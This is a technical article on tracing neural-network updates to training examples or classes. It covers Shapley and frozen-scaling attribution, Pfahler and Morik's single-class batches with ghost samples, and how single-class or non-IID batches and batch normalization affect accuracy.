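| Frozen scaling | −1.5η, +0.5η | −0.75η, −0.25η |

Only the last two always add up to the step, and in the second case they disagree about how to divide it.

The convention in the second row applies Adam's rule to each example's gradient as if it were the whole batch's. *dattri-LLM* offers this kind of calculation, using the running averages from just before the step. The software has to do this during training, while those averages are available. The convention assumes that an example would have the same effect alone as it does in a batch with others, which is wrong whenever examples reinforce or cancel one another.

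The **derivative** convention measures how the result responds to a very small change in c_i. On Adam's first step, a small change in either example doesn't change the sign of the average, so both derivatives are practically zero. More generally, if a step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, the derivatives must cancel when each is multiplied by its c_i, because increasing every c_i by the same percentage doesn't change the step.

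In a method called MAGIC, Lee and colleagues use derivatives to follow the effect of each c_i on the final loss through every step of a run. The method doesn't divide individual updates. It assumes that training responds smoothly to small changes, so they had to add a small constant under the square root in AdamW to keep the results finite.

MAGIC also works with Muon, at least over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues tested it on a model with 86 million weights by removing random sets of text blocks and retraining. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a rank correlation of 0.84. However, the rankings of individual blocks barely correlated with those from AdamW runs on the same blocks (0.005 to 0.040). Muon may not be the cause, since changing only the random seed also left little agreement.

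**The Shapley value.** This convention comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let U(S) be the result of using only the examples in a set S, such as the change in one weight or in the loss on a test example. For a batch of N examples, the Shapley value of example z is

φ_z = (1/N) Σ_k [1 / C(N−1, k−1)] Σ_S [U(S with z) − U(S)]

where k runs from 1 to N, the inner sum covers all sets S of k − 1 other examples, and C(N−1, k−1) is the number of such sets. Equivalently, add the examples one at a time in every possible order and average the change that z makes. For gradients 3 and −1, the first example changes the step by −η if it comes first and by −2η if it comes second, for an average of −1.5η.

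The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, examples with identical effects get equal shares, an example that never changes anything gets zero, and an example's share of the sum of two results is the sum of its shares of each. The last property lets an auditor add up shares over many steps.

The auditor has to determine what update each subset of the batch would have produced, including the empty subset. A batch of 128 examples has 2^128 subsets, so an exact calculation is impossible without a shortcut. With batch normalization, each subset would also need its own pass through the network.

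*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the calculation by holding Adam's state fixed and replacing its scaling with a linear approximation. The result of a step is then approximately a sum over examples. When U is such a sum, an example's Shapley value is its own term, so the fixed state determines the shares and averaging over subsets makes no difference.

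Under **frozen scaling**, the auditor treats the optimizer's scaling as a constant and splits among the examples only the quantity it multiplies. In the table, the gradients 3 and 1 average 2, so Adam divides by 2. Holding that divisor fixed gives shares of −0.75η and −0.25η. This assumes that individual examples don't affect the scaling, which is nearly true for AdamW late in training but false on its first step.

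To choose training data, *OPUS* (2026) and Fan and colleagues freeze the scaling for both AdamW and Muon. They compare candidates within a step, so they drop the contribution of earlier batches, which is the same for every candidate. An auditor who wants shares that add up to the real update would have to add that contribution back.

There is more than one way to freeze Muon's scaling. *OPUS* multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix on the left, while Fan and colleagues use a fixed matrix on the right. In the two-example case above, with the matrices computed from the whole batch, both versions reproduce the update exactly. But for the weight that moved without a gradient, the left-hand version assigns the entire −0.6η to example 1, and the right-hand version assigns it all to example 2. The Shapley value assigns −0.3η to each.

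Success at choosing data doesn't show which version is right. Fan and colleagues selected better data with AdamW's scaling than with their Muon scaling, even for a model trained with Muon. They ran each experiment with only one random seed, but the result suggests that the most useful score for selecting data doesn't have to describe the update that took place.

An auditor can also credit an update to the batch as a whole. This requires no assumption about how the examples interact, so it works with batch normalization and contrastive losses. But the update also depends on earlier batches, because AdamW uses a running average of gradients. With β₁ at 0.9, a common setting, the current batch gets only a tenth of the weight in that average once training is under way. If the batch contains several classes, crediting it as a whole also doesn't show how much each class contributed.

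## How do single-class batches make updates traceable to a class?

An auditor can always trace an update to the batch that produced it, and therefore to a class if every example in the batch belongs to that class. Pfahler and Morik (2021), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, built a tracing method on this idea. They trained classifiers on single-class batches and saved every update to disk. For a new input, they could then calculate how much each class's updates contributed to the output of any linear layer.

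Many explanation methods describe how a finished model reaches its answer, for instance by highlighting the part of a photograph that most affected that answer. Pfahler and Morik wanted to know why the model had learned to give it, so they looked for evidence in the training run.

### Splitting a layer's output by training step

The pre-activation of a layer is its output before the nonlinear function that follows. For a linear layer with weights W and input a, the pre-activation is z = Wa. Training starts from weights W₀ and adds an update Δ_t at each step t, so the finished weights are W₀ + Σ Δ_t. Multiplying by a gives

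z = W₀a + Σ Δ_t a

Each step therefore contributes its own vector, Δ_t a, to the sum, whereas the dual form has one term per example. The sum holds for any optimizer, because Δ_t is the difference between the weights before and after the step. It also holds for convolutional layers, which are linear too.

Pfahler and Morik leave W₀a out of their formula, as if the weights had started at zero. Real networks start from random weights, and those initial weights can still account for part of the output after training.

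The input a comes from the finished network, so the sum explains only what this layer does with its input. The layers below produced that input, and batches of every class trained them. A full explanation would need a separate sum for each layer, and these sums don't combine into one for the whole network.

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* divides a network's pre-activation prediction among training examples instead of training steps. Each example gets a weight, which is positive if the example raises the output and negative if it lowers it.

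### The projection score

A contribution Δ_t a is a vector that can have thousands of entries. To rank the steps, Pfahler and Morik reduce each vector to one number, its dot product with the whole pre-activation:

γ_t = z · (Δ_t a)

They also use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ignores their lengths:

γ̄_t = γ_t / (‖z‖ ‖Δ_t a‖)

Suppose a layer has two outputs and was trained for three steps, each on a single image. Its pre-activation for a new photograph is (4, 3), which has length 5.

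| Source | Contribution | γ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.60 |
| Step on a truck | (3, 1) | 15 | 0.95 |
| Step on a ship | (−1, 2) | 2 | 0.18 |
| Step on a car | (2, −1) | 5 | 0.45 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 25 | |

The γ scores add up to 25, the squared length of z. They always add up to the squared length of z if we include the starting weights, so we can read each score as a fraction of the total, and the truck's is 60 per cent.

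When each step uses one example, each score belongs to that example. Over several epochs, an example is used in several steps, and Pfahler and Morik add up its scores. The examples with the highest totals serve as the explanation. They don't have to come from the predicted class, since an image the network misclassified during training can cause a large correction.

A step can have a positive score, meaning that it lengthened z in its final direction, without favouring the predicted class. Suppose the layer in the table is the last one in the network, and its two outputs are for trucks and cars. The network predicts a truck because 4 is more than 3. The step on the ship lowered the truck output by 1 and raised the car output by 2, so it made a truck less likely even though its score is positive. For the last layer, an auditor should therefore look at the entry for the predicted class, or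 at its lead over the runner-up, instead of γ. This isn't possible in earlier layers, because their entries don't correspond to classes.

### From one example to one class

Training on one example at a time is slow, so Pfahler and Morik adapted the method to batches. An ordinary batch of 128 images from ten equally common classes contains about 13 images of each. We can still calculate γ for the step, but the score reflects all ten classes together.

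In this version, the program shuffles the dataset and groups it by class. It then picks a class at random, favoring common classes, and fills the batch with examples from that class. The epoch ends when the remaining examples can no longer fill the batches, and the next epoch starts with a new shuffle. Every step has a class label, so the scores for each class can be added up or compared.

Pfahler and Morik plot the result as one curve per class for each layer. The curve shows how often the class's updates had a given cosine with the pre-activation, with large contributions counting for more. A peak far to the right means many of the class's updates pointed in the same direction as the final output. The plots show no training examples, so a bank or hospital could use them without revealing personal data, as long as each class is large.

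Attributing an update to one class means little when there are only two classes. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a 70 per cent chance of being a cat and a 30 per cent chance of being a dog. With the usual classification loss, the gradient pushes the cat output up by 0.3 and the dog output down by 0.3. A photograph of a dog pushes both outputs in the opposite directions. Each update teaches the network about both classes, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. With ten classes, an update on cats raises the cat output and spreads the reduction over the nine others, so the class label better describes what the network learned from that update.

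### Equal credit within a batch

A single-class batch still doesn't show what each image contributed. Pfahler and Morik divide a step's score equally among the images in the batch and add up each image's shares over all epochs.

Equal division can be badly wrong for individual examples. In the earlier two-example batch, the examples changed a layer's output by (0.1, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), for a total of (0.3, 0). Equal division gives each example (0.15, 0), although they moved the second component in opposite directions.

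Reshuffling helps by giving an image different neighbours in each epoch, but the 35 epochs of the image experiment below are too few for the differences among neighbours to average out. Suppose each batch contains 88 images, and one image contributes a standard deviation more than its class average in every epoch. After 35 epochs, its extra contributions add up to 35 standard deviations, while chance differences among its 87 neighbours add up to about √(35 × 87), or 55. Both are divided by 88, so the neighbours still affect the image's credit more than the image itself does.

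Pfahler and Morik report that dividing an update equally among a batch's examples gives "unusable values" with mixed batches and better values with single-class batches. They suggest this is because examples of one class vary less, but they give no figures for either claim and didn't test the explanation.

A simpler possibility is that the better lists come entirely from knowing the class. In a single-class batch, every image's credit includes the average contribution of its class. If trucks contributed most to an output, most of the images at the top of the list will be trucks, even if the method can't tell one truck from another. In a mixed batch, a truck shares its credit with cats and frogs, which blurs the differences between classes as well as between individual images. An auditor could check this by replacing the listed trucks with randomly chosen trucks and seeing whether the explanation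 looks any worse.

### Why batch normalization fails on one class

When all the examples in a batch come from one class, batch normalization removes the differences between classes and magnifies the differences within them.

Take a feature that responds to wheels, with values near 2 for trucks and near 0 for cats:

| Class | Values | Normalized within the class | Normalized with ghost samples |
|---|---|---|---|
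| Trucks | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0.81, 0.91, 1.01 |
| Cats | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.01, −0.91, −0.81 |

Normalizing each class separately gives the next layer the same three numbers for trucks and cats, so it can't use the feature to distinguish them. The network also behaves differently at test time, when the normalization layer uses averages stored over many batches.

Pfahler and Morik's solution is to add ghost samples, drawn from all classes in their usual proportions. They pass through the network with the batch and help set the mean and standard deviation, but the loss ignores their outputs. (MosaicML's technique of almost the same name, *Ghost BatchNorm*, is different. It splits a large batch into smaller groups and normalizes each separately.)

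If the layer simply pooled all the examples, a large single-class batch would still dominate the statistics. The whole batch therefore gets only as much weight as one ghost sample. With n ghost samples, the combined mean is

μ = (n·μ_ghost + μ_batch) / (n + 1) = μ_ghost + (μ_batch − μ_ghost) / (n + 1)

The same weights give the combined variance:

σ² = (n·σ²_ghost + σ²_batch) / (n + 1) + n(μ_batch − μ_ghost)² / (n + 1)²

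The last column of the table uses ten ghost samples, five with the value 2 and five with the value 0. Their mean is 1, so a batch of trucks moves the combined mean only to 1.09, and the truck values stay well above the cat values.

The 2021 paper reverses the difference in the formula for the mean, giving μ_ghost − μ_batch. This is almost certainly a misprint, because it would move the mean away from the batch instead of towards it. Even if the software contained the same error, the effect would be small. With the 40 ghost samples in the image experiment, the correct and reversed means differ by 2/41, or about 5 per cent, of the gap between μ_batch and μ_ghost.

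### What the ghost samples add to an update

Ghost samples have no loss of their own, but they affect the gradient because they help set the mean on which the loss depends. Pfahler and Morik describe the updates as mostly based on the single-class batch, but a small calculation suggests that the ghost samples can affect them considerably.

Suppose a feature is w·x, where w is a weight and x an input, and hold the standard deviation at 1 for simplicity. The layer turns the feature into w(x − x̄), where x̄ is the combined mean of the inputs. Let x be 3 for every truck in the batch, and let the 40 ghost samples have an average input of 2. Then x̄ is 83/41, or about 2.02, and the normalized feature changes with w at a rate of 3 − 2.02 = 0.98, compared with 3 without normalization. The ghost samples account for 1.95 of the 2.02 reduction, so they cancel nearly two thirds of the trucks' direct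 effect on this weight.

This assumes that gradients pass through the mean, as they normally do in batch normalization. The ghost samples have the same mix of classes in every batch, so they serve more as a common reference point than as evidence for any particular class. But the update doesn't come only from the trucks, so a step's class label is approximate.

### Photographs

Pfahler and Morik tested the method on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. Each batch had 128 images, including 40 ghost samples (four from each class), which left 88 images for the loss. They trained for 35 epochs with plain SGD, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 and dividing it by ten every ten epochs. The network classified 80 per cent of the test images correctly.

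The run made 11,685 updates, about 334 per epoch. Each loss used 88 images, so an epoch covered about 29,000 of the 50,000 training images. The rest received no credit in that epoch, although the images left out varied between epochs.

In late layers, the predicted class stood out. For a photograph of a truck, updates on trucks had the highest cosines, and the training images with the most credit were also trucks. In the middle layers, related classes contributed to each other's outputs, such as cars to trucks and birds to planes. The curves for early layers were similar for every class, which fits the common finding that these layers detect edges and textures that all classes share.

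The images for the first layer were harder to interpret. Those with the most credit came from various classes, and Pfahler and Morik admit that such a list would confuse a user. They traced the mix of classes to updates made very early in training, when the network had learned almost nothing and its weights changed a lot. The calculation is correct, because those updates are part of the finished weights. But a large early update may only have corrected a poor starting point, and γ can't be used to distinguish such a correction from learning what a truck looks like. An auditor could report early and late steps separately, but would have to decide where to divide the run.

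### Protein networks

The other experiment used ogbg-ppa, a collection of graphs whose nodes are proteins and whose edges are associations between them. The task is to tell which of 37 groups of organisms a graph comes from. Pfahler and Morik trained a network with five graph-convolution layers on single-class batches of 32 graphs and reached 71.5 per cent accuracy, which they describe as comparable to published baselines.

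They examined only the curves for each class, because graphs with more than a hundred nodes are hard to interpret by eye. Only the last two linear layers showed clear differences between classes. They concluded that the network gained little from its depth, and suggested that engineers could use the curves to find such flaws in a model's design. Training a shallower network would test that conclusion. If the shallower network did as well, that would support using the method for debugging, but it wouldn't show that any class received the right amount of credit.

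Momentum makes the class labels on the updates in this experiment less reliable. Pfahler and Morik used Nesterov momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 and saved the resulting parameter changes. In the usual PyTorch implementation, once training is under way, each step gives the current gradient a weight of 1.9 and all earlier gradients a combined weight of 8.1. The batch that gives a step its label therefore supplies less than a fifth of the total weight, and nearly all the rest comes from batches of the other 36 classes.

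The current batch can still matter more than this suggests, because earlier gradients partly cancel. If successive gradients were unrelated and equally long, the current one would account for about half of the step's squared length. Either way, a large part of each step is attributed to the wrong class. The abstract of *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* describes the method as suitable for any iterative optimizer. Training can be split into steps with any such optimizer, but a step belongs to a single class only if the optimizer carries nothing over from earlier batches. With momentum, saving each batch's gradient instead of the weight change would solve the problem, because we could then calculate how much every earlier batch contributed to each step.

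### Storage and time

Pfahler and Morik saved every update in full, without compression, and measured the cost on a single A100 graphics processor.

| | CIFAR-10 | ogbg-ppa |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 129 MB | 7.1 MB |
| Number of updates | 11,685 | 278,500 |
| Storage | 1.5 TB | 1.9 TB |
| Increase in training time | 453% | 54% |
| Time per explanation | 10 minutes | 66 minutes |

The storage needed is the model's size multiplied by the number of updates. Saving the updates made training on CIFAR-10 take about five and a half times as long, mainly because VGG-16 has very large fully connected layers. Explaining a prediction is slow because the program has to read every saved update from disk. Explaining many predictions together is more efficient because the program then reads the updates only once.

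Storing every update would take far more space for a language model. A model with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would need 840 terabytes for 420,000 updates, about the number in DeepSeek's Flash run.

An auditor who needs only a total for each class can avoid nearly all of this storage. The contributions add up, so the program can keep one running sum of updates per class and discard the individual updates. For the CIFAR-10 run, the ten sums would take 1.3 GB instead of 1.5 TB and give the same class totals for any new input. Keeping separate sums for each of the 35 epochs would take about 45 GB and let the auditor set aside the large early updates. The full archive is needed only for ranking images or drawing the curves that show how the cosines vary from step to step.

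### How strong is the evidence?

In its archived publication list, the university group behind the 2021 paper gives only a link to the preprint, with no journal or conference. The work is also part of Pfahler's 2022 thesis, *Some representation learning tasks and the inspection of their models*, which presents two ways of tracking a training run.

The paper gives no accuracy for the same networks trained on mixed batches, so the figures of 80 and 71.5 per cent don't show how single-class batches affected accuracy. Pfahler and Morik did notice that the training loss fell more slowly with single-class batches. If single-class batches change what a network learns, an explanation of the traced network may not apply to the one a developer would otherwise have trained on mixed batches.

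The paper's evidence for its explanations is mostly a few pictures. Trucks at the top of the list for a truck may not reflect what the network learned, because trucks also resemble each other in an untrained network. In the digit experiment by Irie and colleagues, raw pixel similarity alone gave the same answer as the network for three quarters of the test images. A stronger test would compare the lists with those from a simple similarity search, or check whether the class totals predict what happens when a class is left out of training.

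Pfahler and Morik also leave out transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer's linear layers can be split by training step, but its attention layers multiply two learned vectors together. If each vector is a sum over 11,685 steps, their product has a term for every pair of steps, about 137 million terms, and a pair can involve two different classes. Single-class batches are also a problem for language models because, if the class is the next token, a single passage of text contains hundreds of classes.

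### Tracing without single-class batches

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoids both restrictions by following the change in a model's output instead of splitting its final weights. The final output equals the output before training plus the changes from every training step. Each change equals that step's weight update multiplied by the output's average gradient along the straight line between the old and new weights.

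The average is necessary because the gradient changes as the parameter changes. If the output is w² and w moves from 1 to 2, the output rises by 3. The gradient at the start is 2, which would predict a rise of 2, while the average gradient between 1 and 2 is 3, which predicts the correct rise.

The weight update can then be split among the examples that contributed to it, including those from earlier batches that still contribute through momentum. For AdamW, Eichin and colleagues divide each example's gradient by the scaling the optimizer used and give weight decay a separate term. The parts add up to the model's output, but the split still relies on the convention of treating the scaling as fixed. It also assumes that each example has its own loss, independent of the other examples in the batch, which isn't true with ordinary batch normalization.

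The program estimates the average gradient from a limited number of points along the line. With ten points, the sum reproduced only 74.8 per cent of a small transformer's decisions on an arithmetic task. With 100 points, it reproduced all of them, as it did for two image networks.

This confirms that the shares add up to the total, but not that each example's share is right, because many other divisions would give the same total. Eichin and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring weights from an image network, which changed its outputs less than a standard pruning method did. That test supports the credit given to weights, but not to training examples.

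A complete set of scores would have one number for every combination of step, weight, training example and output, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ for a run the size of Pfahler and Morik's CIFAR-10 experiment. Adding up gradients before comparing them with the new input reduces the work considerably. An auditor interested only in classes could add up the gradients within each class at every step, which gives class-level credit even when batches are mixed.

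## What does learning lose when each batch holds one class?

A single-class batch pushes the network towards predicting that class for every input, because the batch has no examples of other classes to counteract this. The effect is easiest to see in the last layer, which produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

With the usual classification loss, the gradient for a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. A photograph of a truck then produces a gradient of −0.9 for the truck logit and +0.1 for each of the other nine, so a gradient descent step raises the truck logit and lowers the others.

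| Batch | Average gradient for the truck logit | Average gradient for each other logit |
|---|---|---|
| One truck | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| 128 trucks | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Equal numbers of all ten classes | 0 | 0 |

In the balanced batch, a tenth of the images contribute −0.9 to each logit's gradient and the rest contribute +0.1, so the average is zero. A random batch of 128 images is rarely perfectly balanced, but its average gradient for a logit is typically only about 0.03 from zero.

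The weights leading into the logits behave in the same way. Some units in the layer below are active for almost every photograph, and a truck batch strengthens their connections to the truck logit, which raises that logit for cats too. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the features of a cat photograph have a dot product of 20 with those of the trucks. One truck batch then raises the cat's truck logit by 1.8 and lowers each of its other logits by 0.2, which increases the predicted probability of a truck from 10 to 45 per cent. In a balanced batch, the changes to the shared units' connections cancel, which keeps the predictions steady but also hides examples from an auditor. Only the features that differ between classes then change the weights.

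Larger single-class batches don't fix this, because averaging reduces only the noise from differences between examples of the same class. Suppose differences between the classes' average gradients make up a tenth of the total variance of single-example gradients, σ². A mixed batch of 128 then estimates the true gradient with variance σ²/128. A single-class batch of 128, with the class chosen at random, has variance 0.9σ²/128 + 0.1σ², about the same as a mixed batch of nine.

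### Two steps instead of one

If the network takes one step on each class in turn, the steps' effects on each logit nearly cancel. They don't cancel completely because each step changes the weights used to compute the next gradient.

Let g_A and g_B be the average gradients for two classes at the starting weights θ. A joint step on the sum of the two losses gives

θ_joint = θ − η(g_A + g_B)

If the network trains on class A first, the weights move by −ηg_A before it sees class B. Let H_B be the matrix of second derivatives of class B's loss, which describes how the gradient for B changes as the weights move. At the new weights, that gradient is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. After the step on B, the weights are

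θ_AB ≈ θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

The two separate steps therefore differ from the joint step by η² H_B g_A. The formula is exact when the loss for B is quadratic.

Suppose a single weight w starts at 0, and the loss is ½(w − 1)² for class A and ½(w + 1)² for class B. The two classes' gradients are then equal and opposite, so a step on both classes together leaves w at 0.

| Learning rate | After the step on A | After the step on B | Joint step |
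|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

The result is biased towards B, the more recent class. The error grows with η², so a learning rate five times as high makes it 25 times as large.

Training on B first would give +0.01 and +0.25, so in this example the effects of the two orders cancel on average. In general, the average over both orders differs from the joint step by ½η²(H_B g_A + H_A g_B). This difference is ½η² times the gradient of g_A · g_B, so a random order moves the weights slightly, on average, towards values where the two classes' gradients have a larger dot product. That could even help the network learn features that suit both classes.

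### Long runs on one class

The error becomes much larger when the network takes many steps on one class before switching. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps on A followed by ten on B leave w at −0.42. With 50 steps on each, w ends at −0.99, close to the −1 that training on B alone would produce. The 50 steps on A have almost no effect on the final value of w, although an auditor could still attribute each of those updates to A.

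If training instead alternates between A and B at every step, w eventually oscillates between −0.05 and +0.05. If the class is chosen at random each time, w is typically 0.23 from zero, because the same class sometimes comes up several times in a row. A fixed rotation therefore disturbs the weights less than a random choice does.

These examples have a curvature (second derivative) of 1. In general, single-class steps are nearly harmless if the learning rate, multiplied by the curvature and by the number of steps before a class returns, is well below 1. When the product is large, the network forgets classes between visits. This has several practical consequences:

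- More classes mean longer gaps. With random selection, a class returns after ten steps on average if there are ten classes, but after a thousand if there are a thousand.
- A network can forget in some directions and not in others. Dang and colleagues found that a few sharply curved directions account for much of the trouble with large batches, and the same directions would suffer most here.
- Most runs lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which shrinks the swings, so the finished model may be better than its earlier behaviour suggests.

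The digit classifier that was later trained on clothing pictures is an extreme case, because its training never returned to digits and it lost more than half its accuracy on them. When Irie and colleagues trained the same kind of network on both datasets together for 5,000 steps, it reached 97 per cent accuracy on digits and 87 per cent on clothing. The network was large enough for both tasks, so the order of the data must have caused the forgetting.

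### Sorted and shuffled data

Databases often store records grouped by label, and shuffling them can take longer than training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much worse training works when such data is left in order.

Some experiments trained simple linear classifiers on five two-class datasets, updating the weights after every record, so each update came from a single class whether or not the data were shuffled. Of all the orderings, shuffling gave the highest accuracy, and putting all the negative records before all the positive ones gave the lowest. This is strong evidence that long runs of one class reduce accuracy, and that single-class updates can work well in random order.

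However, these updates used one example each. Training on single-class batches of 128 makes 1/128 as many updates per epoch, so it needs a higher learning rate to make the same progress, and the higher rate makes the swings larger. Mixed batches avoid this trade-off because averaging cancels the differences between classes.

Neural networks also failed on sorted data. Xu and colleagues trained two text classifiers on 650,000 reviews sorted by rating, with five possible ratings. If the ratings are equally common, each one fills about a thousand consecutive batches of 128 reviews. Both classifiers ended at about 20 per cent accuracy, which a model could reach by giving every review the same rating. A sliding window, which mixes only nearby records, raised the accuracy to about 40 per cent.

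On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 trained on data sorted by class ended with near-zero accuracy. With batches of 512, each class fills only two or three batches in a row, then doesn't return for about 2,500 batches. The order may not be the only cause, because ResNet-50 uses batch normalization. The text classifiers are better evidence of the effect of order, since their standard designs don't include batch normalization.

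Xu and colleagues also tested an order closer to single-class batches, in which they shuffled blocks of the sorted records but not the records inside each block. For linear models, accuracy was higher than with sorted data but lower than with a full shuffle. Each block held many records, so the model still trained on one class for long stretches. The result therefore probably overstates the harm from single-class batches that change class at every step.

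Partial mixing can be enough, though. Xu and colleagues propose a method that picks random blocks, puts them in a buffer and shuffles the records there. For ImageNet, blocks of about 100 images and a buffer holding 1.25 per cent of the data were enough to match the final accuracy of a full shuffle. This buffer holds about 160 blocks, so most of the 1,000 classes are missing from it at any time. A batch can evidently leave out most classes without lasting harm, as long as it mixes many others.

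### One class per client

Federated learning provides more evidence, because participants (usually called clients) often hold very different data. Zhao, Li and colleagues divided three datasets among ten clients in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018). In the most extreme arrangement, each client had only one class. The clients trained separately for one or five epochs, a server averaged their weights, and the process repeated. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate this was than ordinary SGD on shuffled data.

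| Dataset | One class per client | Two classes per client |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6.5 to 11.3 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 37.1 to 51.3 | 14.5 to 15.6 |
| Spoken keywords | 43.6 to 54.5 | 12.2 to 15.1 |

Starting from a network already trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 data didn't help. Its accuracy dropped once the single-class clients began to train it, so single-class training does more than slow down early learning.

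Zhao and colleagues derive a limit on how far the averaged weights can drift from those of ordinary SGD. For clients of equal size that start from the same weights, the limit after one round of T local steps is roughly

η · D · g_max · (a + a² + … + a^(T−1))

Here g_max is the largest average gradient of any class, and a is 1 plus the learning rate times a bound on the curvature. D measures how far a client's mix of classes is from the overall mix. It is the sum of the differences in each class's proportion, and it equals 1.8 for a client that holds only one of ten classes.

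When T is 1, the sum in brackets has no terms, so the drift is zero. Averaging the clients' weights after a single plain SGD step is the same as taking one step on a mixed batch. In the experiments, each CIFAR-10 client had 5,000 images, so it took at least 50 steps before the server averaged the weights. The figures therefore measure the effect of long runs on one class, not the effect of changing class at every step.

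The measurements only partly match the formula. Cutting the batch size from 100 to 10, which gave each client ten times as many local steps, raised the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 from 38 to 51 points. But with the larger batches, training for five local epochs instead of one made no difference. After 50 steps on one class, a client may already have drifted about as far as it will.

A few examples from other classes make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues varied D on CIFAR-10. When D is above 1.6, only one class can exceed its overall proportion, so we can calculate the main class's share exactly.

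| Share of the client's main class | D | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 44.0% |
| 98.2% | 1.764 | 54.4% |
| 91% | 1.62 | 69.1% |
| 10% (all classes equal) | 0 | 81.0% |

Replacing 9 per cent of each client's data recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. A developer could similarly let a few examples of other classes contribute to the loss in each single-class batch. Each update would then be mostly, but not entirely, due to one class, which may be acceptable if accuracy drops a lot without those examples.

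More recent work confirms that the harm depends on the task. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) compares six degrees of imbalance between clients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the imbalance grew, while accuracy on MNIST barely changed until each client had only one label.

Training with single-class clients starts to fail when each client follows its own gradient for many steps and computes the next ones at weights that the other clients don't share. *FederatedFactory* (2026) attributes the collapse to conflict between the clients' gradients, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same gradients conflict in a mixed batch, where they cancel.

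### Separating normalization from order

Batch normalization can spoil training even when every update comes from all classes. In *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*, Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 into five partitions of two classes each and, in one experiment, combined the partitions' updates after every step. Each combined update reflected all ten classes at the same model weights, which rules out an effect of class order. But the normalization layers still used the mean and variance of each partition's own images.

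Dividing the data by class instead of randomly lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by 39 percentage points. In a smaller network, the average first-layer features differed between partitions by 6 to 61 per cent, compared with 1 to 5 per cent when the data was divided randomly.

The researchers then replaced batch normalization in the smaller network with group normalization, which computes its statistics within one image. The network reached 79.2 per cent, as high as with randomly divided data. When the partitions took 20 steps between averagings, the version with group normalization lost 8.9 points and the version with batch normalization lost about 29, so batch normalization caused roughly two thirds of the larger drop.

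Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, reports a related failure on ImageNet. Fifty machines each processed 32 images at a time, two from each of 16 random classes, and combined their gradients into one update. Accuracy was 67 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for random batches. The network had learned to rely on each image having a partner with the same label. When the test batches also contained pairs and the network used those batches' statistics, accuracy rose to 76.5 per cent.

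Ioffe's remedy, batch renormalization, shifts and rescales the normalized features to match running averages over many batches. It brought accuracy back to 78.5 per cent. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) also tested batches whose examples weren't independent, and found that several changes to the normalization roughly halved the error rate in many cases. These batches hardly affected a combination of batch and group normalization.

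Perfectly balanced batches can mislead a network too. In *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure* (2018), Hajaj and Gillies put exactly one image of each class in every batch. The network learned to use the easy images to work out the labels of the hard ones, through the batch's shared means and variances. Its error on CIFAR-10 fell almost to zero when test batches had the same structure, but building such batches requires the labels the network is supposed to predict.

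These results suggest that group normalization is a simpler solution than ghost samples for single-class training. It makes each image's output independent of the batch, so images from other classes don't affect the update through the statistics. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with ghost samples, group normalization would also have freed 40 of the 128 places in each batch for images that count towards the loss. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* has no mixed-batch run for comparison, but the experiment's conditions were fairly mild, with ten classes, a new class for each batch and a small learning rate.

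### Other ways to keep contributions apart

Single-class batches are one of several designs that make updates or weights easier to trace. The table assumes plain SGD, because momentum and AdamW carry gradients over from earlier batches.

| Design | What an auditor can trace | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of one | Each update to one example | Many more steps, idle hardware |
| Single-class batches | Each update to one class | Swings between classes, trouble with batch normalization |
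| Single-source batches | Each update to one source | Swings between sources |
| Neurons assigned to classes | A neuron's changes to its own class and the classes confused with it | A specialized network |
| Gradient routing | Changes in one part of the network to one source | Less sharing between sources |
| Separately trained experts | A whole model to one source | No shared learning, several models to store |

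In an image classifier, a batch of one always holds a single class. Training has the same swings between classes, but each step can be very small because there are so many steps. This design gives the most detailed record of any in the table, but training takes longer, as described earlier.

Batches drawn from a single source, such as a publisher, website or language, suit language models better than single-class batches do. A passage from one source still contains most common words, so the outputs swing less than with a single class, and most language models don't use batch normalization. The order of training still matters wherever sources differ. When Xu and colleagues sorted records by a feature's value instead of by class, training without a shuffle again gave lower accuracy. Long runs of batches from one publisher could therefore cause forgetting even though no class is missing.

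In models that do use batch normalization, the statistics at test time have to match those used in training. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) tested this on part of an object detector that receives five different kinds of input. Detection quality, on a scale where 100 is perfect, depended on how the layer computed its statistics:

| Statistics in training | Statistics at test time | Score |
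|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 39.1 |
| Separate for each kind | Separate for each kind | 39.1 |
| Separate for each kind | Shared | 34.1 |
| Shared | Separate for each kind | 2.1 |

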